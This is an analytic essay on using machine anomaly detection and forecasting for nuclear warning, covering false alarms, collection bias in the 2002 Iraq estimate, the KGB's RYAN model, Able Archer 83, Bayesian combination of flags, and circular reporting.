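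Some systems combine methods. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a system that scores each radar image against earlier images with the same viewing geometry, then uses a trained network to check the high scores and reject false triggers. This can remove many measurement errors, but it cannot show whether a real anomaly matters.

*Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025) used a learned detector to look for unusual orbit changes by Russian satellites around the 2022 invasion. One small group stood out because the number of orbits its satellites completed per day rose very fast just before the invasion. The study traced most of this rise to a single small satellite that a university in Samara had built for teaching. It did not establish the cause, but a small satellite also completes more orbits per day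 as air drag lowers it. The anomaly, which looked like a warning sign only because of its timing, may therefore have had nothing to do with the war.

### False flags across many sites

Suppose an agency checks 50 sites every day, and 1% of the checks flag a site where nothing unusual is happening.

50 sites × 365 days × 0.01 = 182.5 false flags

That is about 183 false flags a year, or one every two days. If the rival disperses its launchers twice a year and the software flags it both times, analysts have to pick out two real events from about 185 flags. A stricter threshold with a false-flag rate of 0.1% would reduce the false flags to about 18 a year, but it would miss more real departures.

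Another remedy is to wait until a site has looked unusual in several images. However, snow or a broken fence can last for days, so the second image often leads to the same false alarm as the first. Waiting also delays the detection of real activity. *SHAZAM* notes the same tradeoff in monitoring natural hazards, where methods that reduce false alarms detect real events later.

Even if the 50 sites were independent, three or more would raise false flags on the same day about five times a year. A report that three missile bases are unusually active on the same morning suggests coordinated preparation much more strongly than a report about one. In practice, the sites share weather, public holidays and the same detector, so their errors cluster. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on the mass screening of people, warns that such shared events push false alerts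 above the level predicted by calculations that assume independence.

### More pictures, more sightings

Photographing a site more often can make activity there appear to increase. Suppose a base's launchers leave their garages on 10% of days, and a satellite photographs the base once a week. Over four weeks, analysts can expect 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 sightings, and there is a 66% chance that they see no launchers outside. Then relations worsen and the agency orders an image every day. Even if the launchers' routine stays the same, analysts can expect 28 × 0.1 = 2.8 sightings over the next four weeks, and the chance of at least one is 95%.

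The launchers are outside as often as before. But an analyst comparing the two months finds no sightings in the first and three in the second, just as the crisis began. The report may well describe this as increased activity, and the crisis makes that easy to believe.

Dividing by the number of looks, meaning usable images, corrects the simplest form of the error, since 0.4 sightings in 4 looks and 2.8 in 28 are both rates of 10%. Cueing, in which one sighting prompts more images, makes the correction harder. Say ten scheduled images produce one sighting, which prompts two more images that afternoon, both showing the same launchers. The log now has three sightings in twelve looks, a rate of 25%, although there was only one outing. To avoid this, the agency has to record why it took each image, calculate the rate from scheduled images alone and count each outing once.

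The risk grows when software does the cueing. Scott Herman of the satellite company Maxar told Photonics Focus that cueing once took rooms full of people and now happens at massive scale, "sometimes with no human intervention at all". Another company, BlackSky, automatically orders sharper images of places where heat sensors suggest fighting. A false first detection can therefore lead to many follow-up images before any analyst has looked at the detection.

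Extra satellites may also pass at different hours. Many imaging satellites cross a given place at the same time each day, while BlackSky takes pictures from dawn to dusk. If a launcher crew has always drilled at dawn, an agency that used only mid-morning images will first see the drill when it buys dawn images in a crisis. Dividing by the number of looks does not correct for this, because the old images never covered that hour. Analysts need to compare the new dawn images with earlier dawn images, and without them they have no baseline.

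### Suspected chemical sites in Iraq

American analysts appear to have made this mistake over Iraq in 2002, when people rather than software interpreted the images. In an official estimate that October, they judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Their main evidence was satellite images of trucks moving goods to and from ammunition depots. Some of the trucks were "Samarra-type" tankers, which analysts associated with chemical shipments in the late 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War. From March 2002, they believed such traffic was increasing and inferred that Iraq was adding to its stockpile. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpile and no credible sign that production had resumed.

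A presidential commission that reported on the failure in 2005 compared the supposed increase in activity with the record of image collection. Collection against Iraqi weapons targets had more than doubled in 2001 and 2002. The United States began expanded coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites in March 2002. Analysts began to notice the new activity that same month, and not all of them knew that coverage had expanded.

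The commission formally found that the observed increase "may have been the result of increased imagery collection". Elsewhere it wrote more bluntly, while admitting to some oversimplification, that the United States had been taking more pictures of the trucks and that Iraq had not been using them more often. The commission therefore established that analysts took the extra sightings as a sign of extra activity without allowing for the extra images, but not how much of the increase the images explained.

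The commission also distinguished sites by whether satellites had photographed them regularly before March 2002. A rise in activity at sites with regular coverage could reflect a change in Iraqi behaviour, but analysts had no earlier level for comparison at the others. The Al Musayyib Barracks, one of the sites that mattered most to the estimate, had no regular coverage before then. After the war, NGA re-examined the images with the help of interviews and ground inspections and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply.

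But the commission's explanation gave less weight to the surge in collection than to the analysts' belief that the tankers indicated chemical weapons at all. Correctly calculating the rate of tanker sightings per image would have removed the apparent increase without changing that belief.

A log of changes in collection, attached to every chart of activity, would have made the collection error easier to catch by showing analysts that the line rose when the satellites' orders changed. The log should also record updates to the detection software, since a new model that finds more trucks in the same pictures also raises the count. Analysts can also catch such errors by using control sites, which are places that receive the same increase in coverage but have no connection with the suspected activity. If truck sightings rise equally at ordinary supply depots, extra pictures or a general rise in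 traffic are better explanations than a secret chemical programme.

### When a crisis changes normal behaviour

An anomaly score built on peacetime data measures how far activity departs from peacetime behaviour. In a crisis, militaries cancel leave, move convoys at night, post extra guards and hide vehicles that they used to park in the open. All of this may get very high anomaly scores, but governments already know that the situation is abnormal. They need to know what the rival intends, which the scores do not measure.

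The observing state also behaves differently. It may fly more patrols near the rival's borders or put some of its own forces on alert, and the rival may send out its launchers in response. The baseline contains no earlier case in which both sides acted this way, so analysts cannot use it to estimate how many launchers to expect outside their bases. Control sites such as ordinary barracks also become less useful, because a general mobilisation changes activity there too.

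Past crises and large exercises are a better comparison than ordinary weeks, but there are few of them, so describing them can be more useful than giving a score. An analyst might write that a yard that is now empty was also empty in three of the last 60 scheduled images, each time during an announced exercise, and that no exercise has been announced this time. This shows the reader why the empty yard is unusual and how little evidence there is about what it means.

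### Counting Russian submarines

Comparison with normal activity can also reduce alarm. In *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, Withorne used free European satellite images to check Russian nuclear threats against the number of missile submarines in port at Gadzhiyevo, the Northern Fleet base for Russia's submarine deterrent. Missile submarines are easier to count than launchers because they are more than 150 metres long and hard to hide at a pier. Withorne identified them by eye, using older, sharper images as a guide.

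| Date | Submarines in port | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2022 | 5 of the 7 then operational | Day before the invasion of Ukraine |
| 26 February 2022 | Probably 2 | Two days after the invasion began |
| 24 October 2022 | 1 or 2 | Russian "dirty bomb" claims, two days before an exercise |
| March 2023 | 3 to 4 | Renewed nuclear threats |

In March 2023 the count matched what Withorne considers normal operations, and she argues that this helped discredit the threats. She treats the low counts of February and October 2022 as evidence that the threats made then were serious, though she notes that departures on this scale usually accompany nuclear exercises.

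There is a good case for the more harmless reading of the October activity, because Russia was about to hold Grom, its yearly nuclear exercise. The Pentagon's spokesman said that Russia had given notice of the exercise and that it was routine (Defense One, 2022). According to The Barents Observer (2022), the Tula, one of the Northern Fleet's missile submarines, took part. A baseline made from all months would flag one or two submarines in port as unusual, but one made from earlier exercise periods might not.

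Arms Control Today's *NATO, Russia Conduct Simultaneous Nuclear Exercises* reports that a Western official thought at the time that the war made it harder to be sure the Russian activity was "actually an exercise and not something else". John Kirby, the White House spokesman on national security, pointed out that Russian nuclear units "train extensively at this time of year". On 24 October, the date of the satellite image with one or two submarines, American officials said they had seen no sign of planned nuclear use and had no reason to raise their own alert level, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Officials*. They also had secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell how much the comparison with earlier years contributed to their judgment.

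The submarine counts are weak evidence. They cover only a few dates, and the sharp fall in February 2022 appears between an ordinary photograph and a radar image taken three days later, so the change of sensor could explain part of it. The reassuring count also has limits, because five of seven submarines were in port the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, more than in March 2023.

Analysts at Beyond Parallel, a project that studies North Korea, stated a similar limit in their findings. They examined 15 satellite images, taken over two months, of the Sinpo South shipyard, where many observers expected North Korea to launch a new missile submarine or test a missile (Beyond Parallel, 2022). The activity did not suggest that either was imminent, but the analysts warned that North Korea could still do both at very short notice.

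## Scoring signs of nuclear preparation

A high anomaly score shows that activity at a missile base is far from normal, but not that it is preparation for war. To judge whether it is, warning analysts use a method called indications and warning. Before any crisis, they list what a rival would have to do before an attack, such as bring warheads to its launchers, recall crews and protect its leaders. For each task, they identify an event that a satellite, a listening post or an agent could observe. Collectors watch for these events, and analysts issue a warning when enough are present.

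Without such a list, analysts can explain away almost any event in isolation. In May 1984 American analysts reviewed a run of unusual Soviet military activity and judged that each action had "its own military or political purpose sufficient to explain it". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review of American intelligence by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, criticises this reasoning. A second estimate that August attributed the appearance of high-level command posts to a one-time exercise, but the posts were still operating long after the exercise had ended.

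A separate warning staff had meanwhile listed the same kind of activity as indicators, including reservist call-ups, tractor factories that had switched to building tanks, and the army's refusal to lend its trucks for the harvest. CIA director William Casey sent the list to President Reagan in June 1984. He wrote that some of the Soviet behaviour might be bluster, but that measures that reduced the Soviet Union's military strength or public goodwill were better evidence of real concern.

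### A weighted checklist

Software can apply Casey's idea by giving each indicator a weight and adding up the weights of those observed. In the invented example below, there are six indicators, and the software issues a warning when the total reaches 10 points.

| Indicator | Weight | Large open exercise | Concealed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers leave their base | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| More submarines than usual go to sea | 3 | 3 | 0 |
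| The army cancels leave | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cities hold civil defence drills | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Warheads leave storage | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leaders move to protected command posts | 5 | 0 | Unknown, counted as 0 |
| **Score** | | **10** | **8** |

The exercise sets off the warning but the attack does not, because a government planning a surprise attack keeps its submarines, soldiers and cities on their normal routine. A threshold of 8 would catch the attack but also every large exercise. The Soviet Union held one such exercise in March and April 1984, with about 23 missile submarines taking part in the most extensive dispersal of its kind that American intelligence had detected. Soviet forces also launched 33 missiles, but no attack followed.

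The last zero in the table is a separate mistake, because nobody knows where the leaders are. The score should be a range from 8 to 13, which straddles the threshold. American analysts made the same error without software in November 1983. They knew that some Soviet air units had raised their readiness, and they assumed that units they knew nothing about had not.

Adding weights can also count one decision more than once. If a single order cancels leave and starts the civil defence drills, the program adds four points for what may be one precaution. Programmers also have to decide how long an observation stays on the list. If it never expires, the program will add the points for a drill in March to those for a dispersal in September as though both were part of the same preparations.

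The threshold depends partly on which error a government fears more. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, reports that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack. It attributes the Chinese concern to doubts about whether China could detect a surprise strike on its nuclear forces in time. A government with such doubts has reason to accept a lower threshold, even though it produces more false warnings.

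A trained model can use the same sum but with weights learned from past cases. Engineers give it these cases, each with the indicators that were present and a label for what happened next. If armies cancelled leave before most of the wars in the collection and in few of the quiet periods, training gives that indicator a large weight. The model then converts the sum into a probability. More complex models can learn combinations, such as that departing launchers matter more when warheads have also left storage. All these models need enough past cases of the event they are meant to predict.

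### The KGB's computer model

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, had two related efforts named RYAN (or VRYAN), from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. One was a worldwide search for indicators, begun in 1981. The other was a computer model, operating since 1979, that scored the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States.

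The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess that balance without a computer. According to the Advisory Board, the model held 40,000 weighted elements. American officials never learned what the elements were, but the KGB reportedly based them on the military, political and economic factors that it thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month.

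The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | Actual result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. There is little evidence that the score was meant to trigger anything beyond this warning. The declassified text contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and the model was apparently not connected to any military operational plan.

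KGB analysts made the large assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated Soviet weakness as a sign of danger. But this meant the model's score could fall when nobody was preparing for war. If the score was a simple ratio of Soviet to American power, it would fall from 45 to 40 if American power grew by 12.5% while Soviet power stood still. A few good years for the American economy and bad ones for the Soviet economy could cause much of that drop.

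The model may still have been right about Soviet vulnerability. American intelligence later ran approximate simulations, which suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But a sound estimate of an American attack's effects was not evidence that one was coming. By 1984 the Soviet Union was already well below its supposed safe level of 60, and the United States had not attacked.

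Much of this account comes from defectors and secret informants, but there is some support for the general idea elsewhere. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes a paper from the period that mentions a Soviet method for cataloguing and computerising the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The paper quotes praise for the results as "highly objective" and "empirically provable". The Advisory Board suspected that a computed score appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

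### What collectors sent to Moscow

The search for indicators depended on KGB officers in foreign capitals. In 1981 the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, ordered a new institute to write the list of signs to look for, and refused requests for more time. Some officers thought the hurry produced a poor list. The list included obvious items, such as NATO war plans and the aircraft that would serve as President Reagan's flying headquarters. But officers also had to track gold on Wall Street and the movement of expensive jewellery and rare paintings. Officers in London later received orders to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices.

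In February 1983 Moscow began to require a report every two weeks, even from stations that had no new information. The London officers working on RYAN did not believe an American surprise attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. Yet the station kept sending alarming material because Moscow kept asking for it.

The Advisory Board gives several examples from March 1984. The head of the London station had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American air base in England. The information came from a British newspaper, but the station sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. The station also forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow singled out that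 report for praise.

British hospitals need donors every year, so the report could have meant something only if blood drives had become more frequent than usual, and the list gave no baseline for judging sightings. KGB cables also normally left out specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from an agent's report. According to the Advisory Board, even harmless items from public sources entered the RYAN database. Leaders' fears led to more requests, which produced more reports that added to those fears.

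Engineers could recreate the problem in software that reads satellite images, even though software has no motive to please headquarters. If they retrain a model on the alerts that analysts accept, and the analysts already expect war, the model will learn to send more alerts that support that expectation.

### The Soviet alert of November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter, uses declassified records to correct an earlier article that dated the exercise from 2 to 11 November. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts the exercise's fictional scenario, in which fighting in the Middle East draws in the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fall to a Soviet offensive. That year's exercise tested new release procedures and simulated moving up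 through successive alert phases. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The Advisory Board lists the Soviet response:

- Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.
- Flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, except for intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them.
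- Some units stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock, with priority targets assigned.
- On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

The alert was apparently over by 11 November. American intelligence learned its full extent only two weeks after the exercise. Analysts had at first seen nothing odd in the pause in flying because it coincided with the Russian Revolution holiday. A computed baseline that allowed for the holiday could also have made the pause look normal.

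Historians and intelligence officials still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer worried them, and thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It also found the depth of the concern hard to gauge, because American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war. A CIA study (1997) also judged that real fear was closer to the truth than the theory that the war scare was disinformation. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure*, drawing on 57 American intelligence documents, says the world was on "the edge of the nuclear abyss" in 1983.

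Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects this account, arguing that the Soviet Union and its allies watched Able Archer calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. This seems to contradict the Advisory Board's statement that the computer model had run since 1979, though the two claims may concern different parts of RYAN. The board also reports that the KGB did not assemble a special section of 50 officers to process RYAN reports until the winter of 1983–84, which fits Miles's view that the search for indicators was still immature.

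The dates also suggest that a RYAN finding did not set off the alert. Unusual military preparations began on 20 October, and flying stopped on 4 November, several days before Moscow asked its stations about American bases, so the replies cannot have caused these measures. The declassified report gives a score of 45 for 1984 but none for November 1983. Earlier RYAN reports may well have made Soviet leaders more suspicious, but no public evidence shows that the computer's score changed the readiness of any unit.

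### No examples to learn from

Horowitz and colleagues think that a better-run RYAN would still have failed to predict an attack. They write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. No state has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, and the two atomic bombings of 1945 are no help because they hit a country without nuclear weapons in the last days of a world war.

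Because data is lacking, the designers of a weighted checklist don't know which events would come before an attack and can include only those they think of. A trained model has no positive cases from which to learn weights. Horowitz and colleagues argue that, at best, it can flag some behaviour as outside the norm.

They add that good data on military movements would still not show what the rival's leaders have decided, just as a perfect count at the empty base could not show what those leaders intend.

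The events of 1983 show how difficult it would be to build a training set. An engineer could enter the grounded aircraft, the moved warheads and the urgent telegrams as indicators, but would also have to label what Soviet leaders intended. "Preparing to strike first", "afraid of an attack" and "monitoring an exercise" all still have defenders more than forty years later, so a model trained on one of these labels would learn the engineer's opinion of the case.

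One reply is that wars and missile tests do supply data. States have mobilised their armies many times, with and without invading afterwards. CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that a missile launch is the last step in a sequence of activities, and claims that AI could use earlier steps to assess threats. The paper gives no test results, but the general point is reasonable. North Korea's frequent missile tests have provided repeated examples of launchers driving out and crews preparing to fire.

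Mobilisation data can train a model to recognise when an army is preparing to fight, but they are weaker evidence of whether it will. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and withdrew some of them, then massed troops again and invaded in February 2022. Given many such pairs, a model might find a difference that people had overlooked between build-ups that lead to war and those that don't. But a nuclear attack need not follow a mobilisation, and a government that wanted to destroy its rival's launchers in their bases would have a strong reason not to mobilise first.

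Missile tests are better data for the narrower question of whether a crew will fire within hours. A model could plausibly learn to predict this, which would be valuable in a crisis. It could not learn from tests alone to tell a test from an attack, because every launch in its training data was a test. An attack might also involve many launchers at once, more concealment, and none of the measuring equipment used at test sites. The reply therefore succeeds for launch preparations and conventional war, but does not refute the argument about nuclear intent.

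### Current warning and forecasting systems

Much current work aims to detect preparations earlier. US Northern Command, the headquarters that defends North America, tried this in its Global Information Dominance Experiments. After the third, in July 2021, its commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters that machine learning could alert staff to changes, such as a growing number of cars in a car park, and prompt them to direct another sensor there. He said this could give leaders days of notice rather than minutes or hours. His claim was about how early the alerts came, not how often they were right, and no exercise can test the software on a real nuclear attack.

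Rhombus Power, an American company, sells forecasts. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the company has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force and, according to a trade publication, tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, wrote that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American national security apparatus did. Rhombus officials also credit the company with calming a flare-up between India and Pakistan.

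The best-known figure for the system's performance is a 78% hit rate in 2023, when its software made about 32,000 predictions and 25,000 were accurate. The New Republic comments that this might not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. The figure doesn't show whether the system is good at nuclear warning, because the article doesn't specify what the predictions were about, how hard they were or who judged them.

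Suppose there are 32,000 predictions of whether a particular missile unit will disperse on a particular day, and units disperse in 32 of those cases. Three hypothetical systems might perform as follows.

| System | Dispersals predicted | Dispersals missed | False alarms | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a quiet day | 0 | 32 | 0 | 31,968 (99.9%) |
| Predicts every dispersal | 32 | 0 | 7,000 | 25,000 (78%) |
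| Misses every dispersal | 0 | 32 | 6,968 | 25,000 (78%) |

The system with the highest hit rate is useless for warning because it gives the same answer every day. The other two have identical hit rates, although one catches every dispersal and the other catches none. Even the one that catches them all raises 7,000 false alarms along with its 32 correct warnings. When an event is rare, the hit rate depends almost entirely on quiet days, so a buyer needs to know the system's recall and precision on the rare events.

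Forecasts are more accurate where violence is common. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* describes CAST, a model from the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, which employs some 150 researchers to record riots, battles and attacks. CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. Criminal gangs had already been fighting there, and ACLED's chief data scientist says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict.

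Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds CAST and two other public models useful only where strife is already under way. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict, which agrees with the argument of Horowitz and colleagues. A first nuclear attack would start a new conflict, and one of a new kind.

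RAND, an American research organisation, completed a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting in February 2026. Anthony Vassalo, who leads RAND's work on prediction technology, calls it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted. At The Economist's request, the system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The forecast used no classified intelligence, and nobody checked its inputs or result, although analysts normally would for a government client.

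A single forecast of 20% is almost impossible to grade because it allows for either outcome. As with a detector's scores, someone would have to check many such forecasts against what happened. A hundred would give a rough idea, but rarer events need far more. If a system put the yearly chance of a nuclear attack at one in a thousand for each pair of rivals, and if that were accurate, 5,000 yearly forecasts would cover only about five attacks. The world has had only a handful of nuclear-armed rivalries, for a few decades each, which gives far fewer than 5,000 yearly forecasts to check.

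## Combining a machine finding with other intelligence

Analysts rarely judge a machine finding on its own. In an all-source assessment, they combine it with other intelligence and with what they already know about how common the event it reports is. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of the event if analysts know the relevant numbers. In nuclear warning they mostly have to guess those numbers, but the rule still shows why a second report can change the assessment a great deal or hardly at all.

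### What one flag is worth

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. A claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, because it is true in one case for every 999 in which it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, analysts start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is preparing to use nuclear weapons. Ideally, this prior probability would come from the base rate, which is how often such preparations occur. A program that scores satellite images flags 95% of real preparations, but it also flags 1% of cases where there are none. One morning the program raises a flag, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95.

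new odds = (1 ÷ 999) × 95 ≈ 0.095

probability = 0.095 ÷ 1.095 ≈ 9%

This is low because real cases are rare, even though the program catches 95% of them. In 100,000 situations like this one, the rival would be preparing in 100, and the program would flag 95 of those. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 situations. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags would be correct.

The flag is probably false, but it raises the chance that a rival is preparing to use nuclear weapons almost ninetyfold, to 9%. Few governments would ignore that risk.

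The result also depends heavily on the prior. If a severe crisis had already led analysts to put the chance at 1 in 20, the same flag would raise it to 83%. Analysts have no past cases from which to calculate either prior, so two careful people can agree on how reliable the software is and still reach very different conclusions.

Analysts can also count the same event in both the prior and the flag. Suppose they raise their prior to 1 in 20 because the rival's army has cancelled leave. If the program also uses cancelled leave as an indicator, the cancellation may have helped trigger the flag. Multiplying the higher prior by the full 95 would then count the cancellation twice.

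### What a second flag adds

Suppose that a second program, which analyses intercepted radio traffic, also raises a flag. It has the same error rates as the image program, and the two programs' errors are independent. The second flag multiplies the odds by 95 again, from 0.095 to about 9, and raises the probability to 90%.

The other program's agreement is much weaker evidence if it also scores satellite images and is prone to the same mistakes. Suppose it still catches 95% of real preparations but repeats half of the original program's false alarms. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. The odds rise from 0.095 to 0.18, and the probability from 9% to 15%.

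The table shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a second flag.

| How often the other program repeats a false flag | Likelihood ratio of its flag | Probability after both flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 95 | 90% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 95% | 1 | 9% |

If one program repeats even one in ten of the other's false flags, the result falls from 90% to about 50%. To find out which row applies, an agency would have to collect past false flags from one program and run the other on the same cases. It could not work this out from the two programs' ordinary error rates.

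A gap in the evidence, such as a check that finds nothing, should also change the assessment. If the independent radio program raises no flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.99, and the chance of nuclear preparations falls from 9% to about 0.5%. But this result can reassure analysts only if someone reports it. An agency that writes up follow-up checks only when they find something will gradually collect confirmations of claims that its own sensors have mostly contradicted.

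Evidence that confirms a machine finding may not support the conclusions drawn from it. If image-analysis software reports that six launchers have left their base, a radar image can confirm that they have gone, but not why. Once analysts accept that the launchers have gone, the radar image has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that the rival is preparing to use nuclear weapons.

Analysts could truthfully report that two independent sensors had confirmed the finding, and a reader could mistake this for confirmation of the threat. Analysts would learn more about the threat from evidence that helps distinguish an attack from an exercise, such as advance notice of an exercise or warheads leaving storage.

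### How reports lose their independence

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same examples. If annotators labelled a type of grain trailer as a missile launcher, every model trained on those images may repeat the error. Similarly, two models trained without images of snow-covered launchers may both report an empty yard after the first snowfall.

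NGA is making its human and machine judgements more dependent on each other. Whitworth said in May 2025 that the agency was starting to train industry's best models on NGA's own reporting. A year later Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described a "virtuous data cycle" in which analysts' observations go back into the agency's AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. This should improve the models wherever the analysts were right. But if analysts have misread a site for years, a model trained on their reports may misread it the same way, and its matching output will look like new evidence for the old view.

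An analyst may also receive a government program's detection and a company's report on the same base without noticing that both used the same satellite image. Cloud or netting that misled one could then mislead the other. Companies' reports increasingly depend on software too. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says* reports that NGA's head of commercial operations said in May 2026 that 85 to 90% of the contracts awarded so far under Luno, the agency's program for buying unclassified commercial analysis, used some form of AI.

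Cueing also weakens independence. NGA uses AI to send "tip-off and alerts to systems, collectors and analysts", so a machine finding can determine where the next sensor looks and what people expect it to find. Suppose analysts hear that six launchers have left and search the nearby roads for them. If one truck in 200 looks like a launcher from above and the search covers 400 trucks, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one lookalike even if no launcher is there. A report of "a possible launcher near the base" would then be almost as likely after a false alarm as after a real departure. This error is separate from mistaking extra pictures for extra activity, and dividing by the number of images would not correct it.

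Analysts' readings are no longer independent once they have seen the software's answer. Baker said that he starts his analysis of a new image by running computer vision on it, and that the computer already helps him decide which images to look at. This is sensible given the volume of imagery, but an analyst who opens an image because software has marked an empty yard is checking the software's claim rather than making a fresh observation. The check is useful because the analyst may still catch a mistake by the software, but it has less value than the same conclusion from someone who had not seen the mark.

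### Uranium from Niger

In circular reporting, one piece of information reaches readers by several routes, and they mistake it for several pieces. The US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq documented an example that involved no software. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports, all based on information from a single foreign intelligence service, about a supposed deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger.

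In November 2002, a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and believed it. To an American reader, this could look like confirmation from another country's intelligence service. The following March, the United States learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents that Washington had given to UN nuclear inspectors, who found that they were forged.

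If American analysts had treated the French statement as independent, they might have multiplied the odds by a large number. Its likelihood ratio was actually close to 1, because France would probably have said the same thing whether the documents were true or false. An official British review concluded in 2004 that a similar British claim rested on other intelligence, so the case does not show that every report on the subject came from those papers.

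Secrecy makes such loops hard to notice. To protect a source, a service may describe it too vaguely for readers to see that another service used the same one. The KGB's cables of the 1980s had the same weakness.

In a few minutes, software within one agency could make a single finding look like two. For example, an image model might report six missing launchers, and a database might store the report as an observation. An indicator program then reads the database and raises its warning score. A chatbot summarises the observation and the higher score for an analyst. Both come from one image, but the analyst can discover this only if each entry links to it.

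### What American analytic standards require

Congress demanded better analytic standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the failed estimate on Iraqi weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, responded with two directives, ICD 203 and ICD 206, that are directly relevant to machine findings.

ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), directs analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, consider other explanations and separate information from judgement. It also gives a fixed scale of probability terms. The right-hand column below places the invented example on that scale.

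| Term | Probability | Position of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | One flag (9%), or two flags when the other program repeats half of false flags (15%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Two flags when the other program repeats a tenth of false flags (47%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Two independent flags (90%) |
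| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

After both flags, an analyst who recognises the shared error would call nuclear preparations "very unlikely", while one who mistakenly treats the programs as independent would call them "very likely". Readers could not tell from the term alone which assumption the analyst had made, because either judgement would be clear and properly worded.

The scale is also coarse at the low end, where most probabilities in nuclear warning fall. It has no term for the original 0.1%. "Very unlikely" covers the 9% after one flag, but sounds too reassuring for a ninety-fold increase. ICD 203 partly deals with this by requiring analysts to say how a major judgement has changed since earlier reports.

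Percentages would be more precise, and the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with them in two of its major product lines in January 1976, according to the CIA-published history *ICs Struggle to Express*. But a precise number can mislead when the prior is a guess. If an assessment reported 9% without mentioning the prior of 1 in 1,000, readers would not see the assumption on which the result most depends.

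Under ICD 203, confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might consider an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one blurred image. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, ICD 203 did not define the levels of confidence, and agencies have used them inconsistently. One agency's "moderate confidence" in a machine finding may therefore mean something different from another's.

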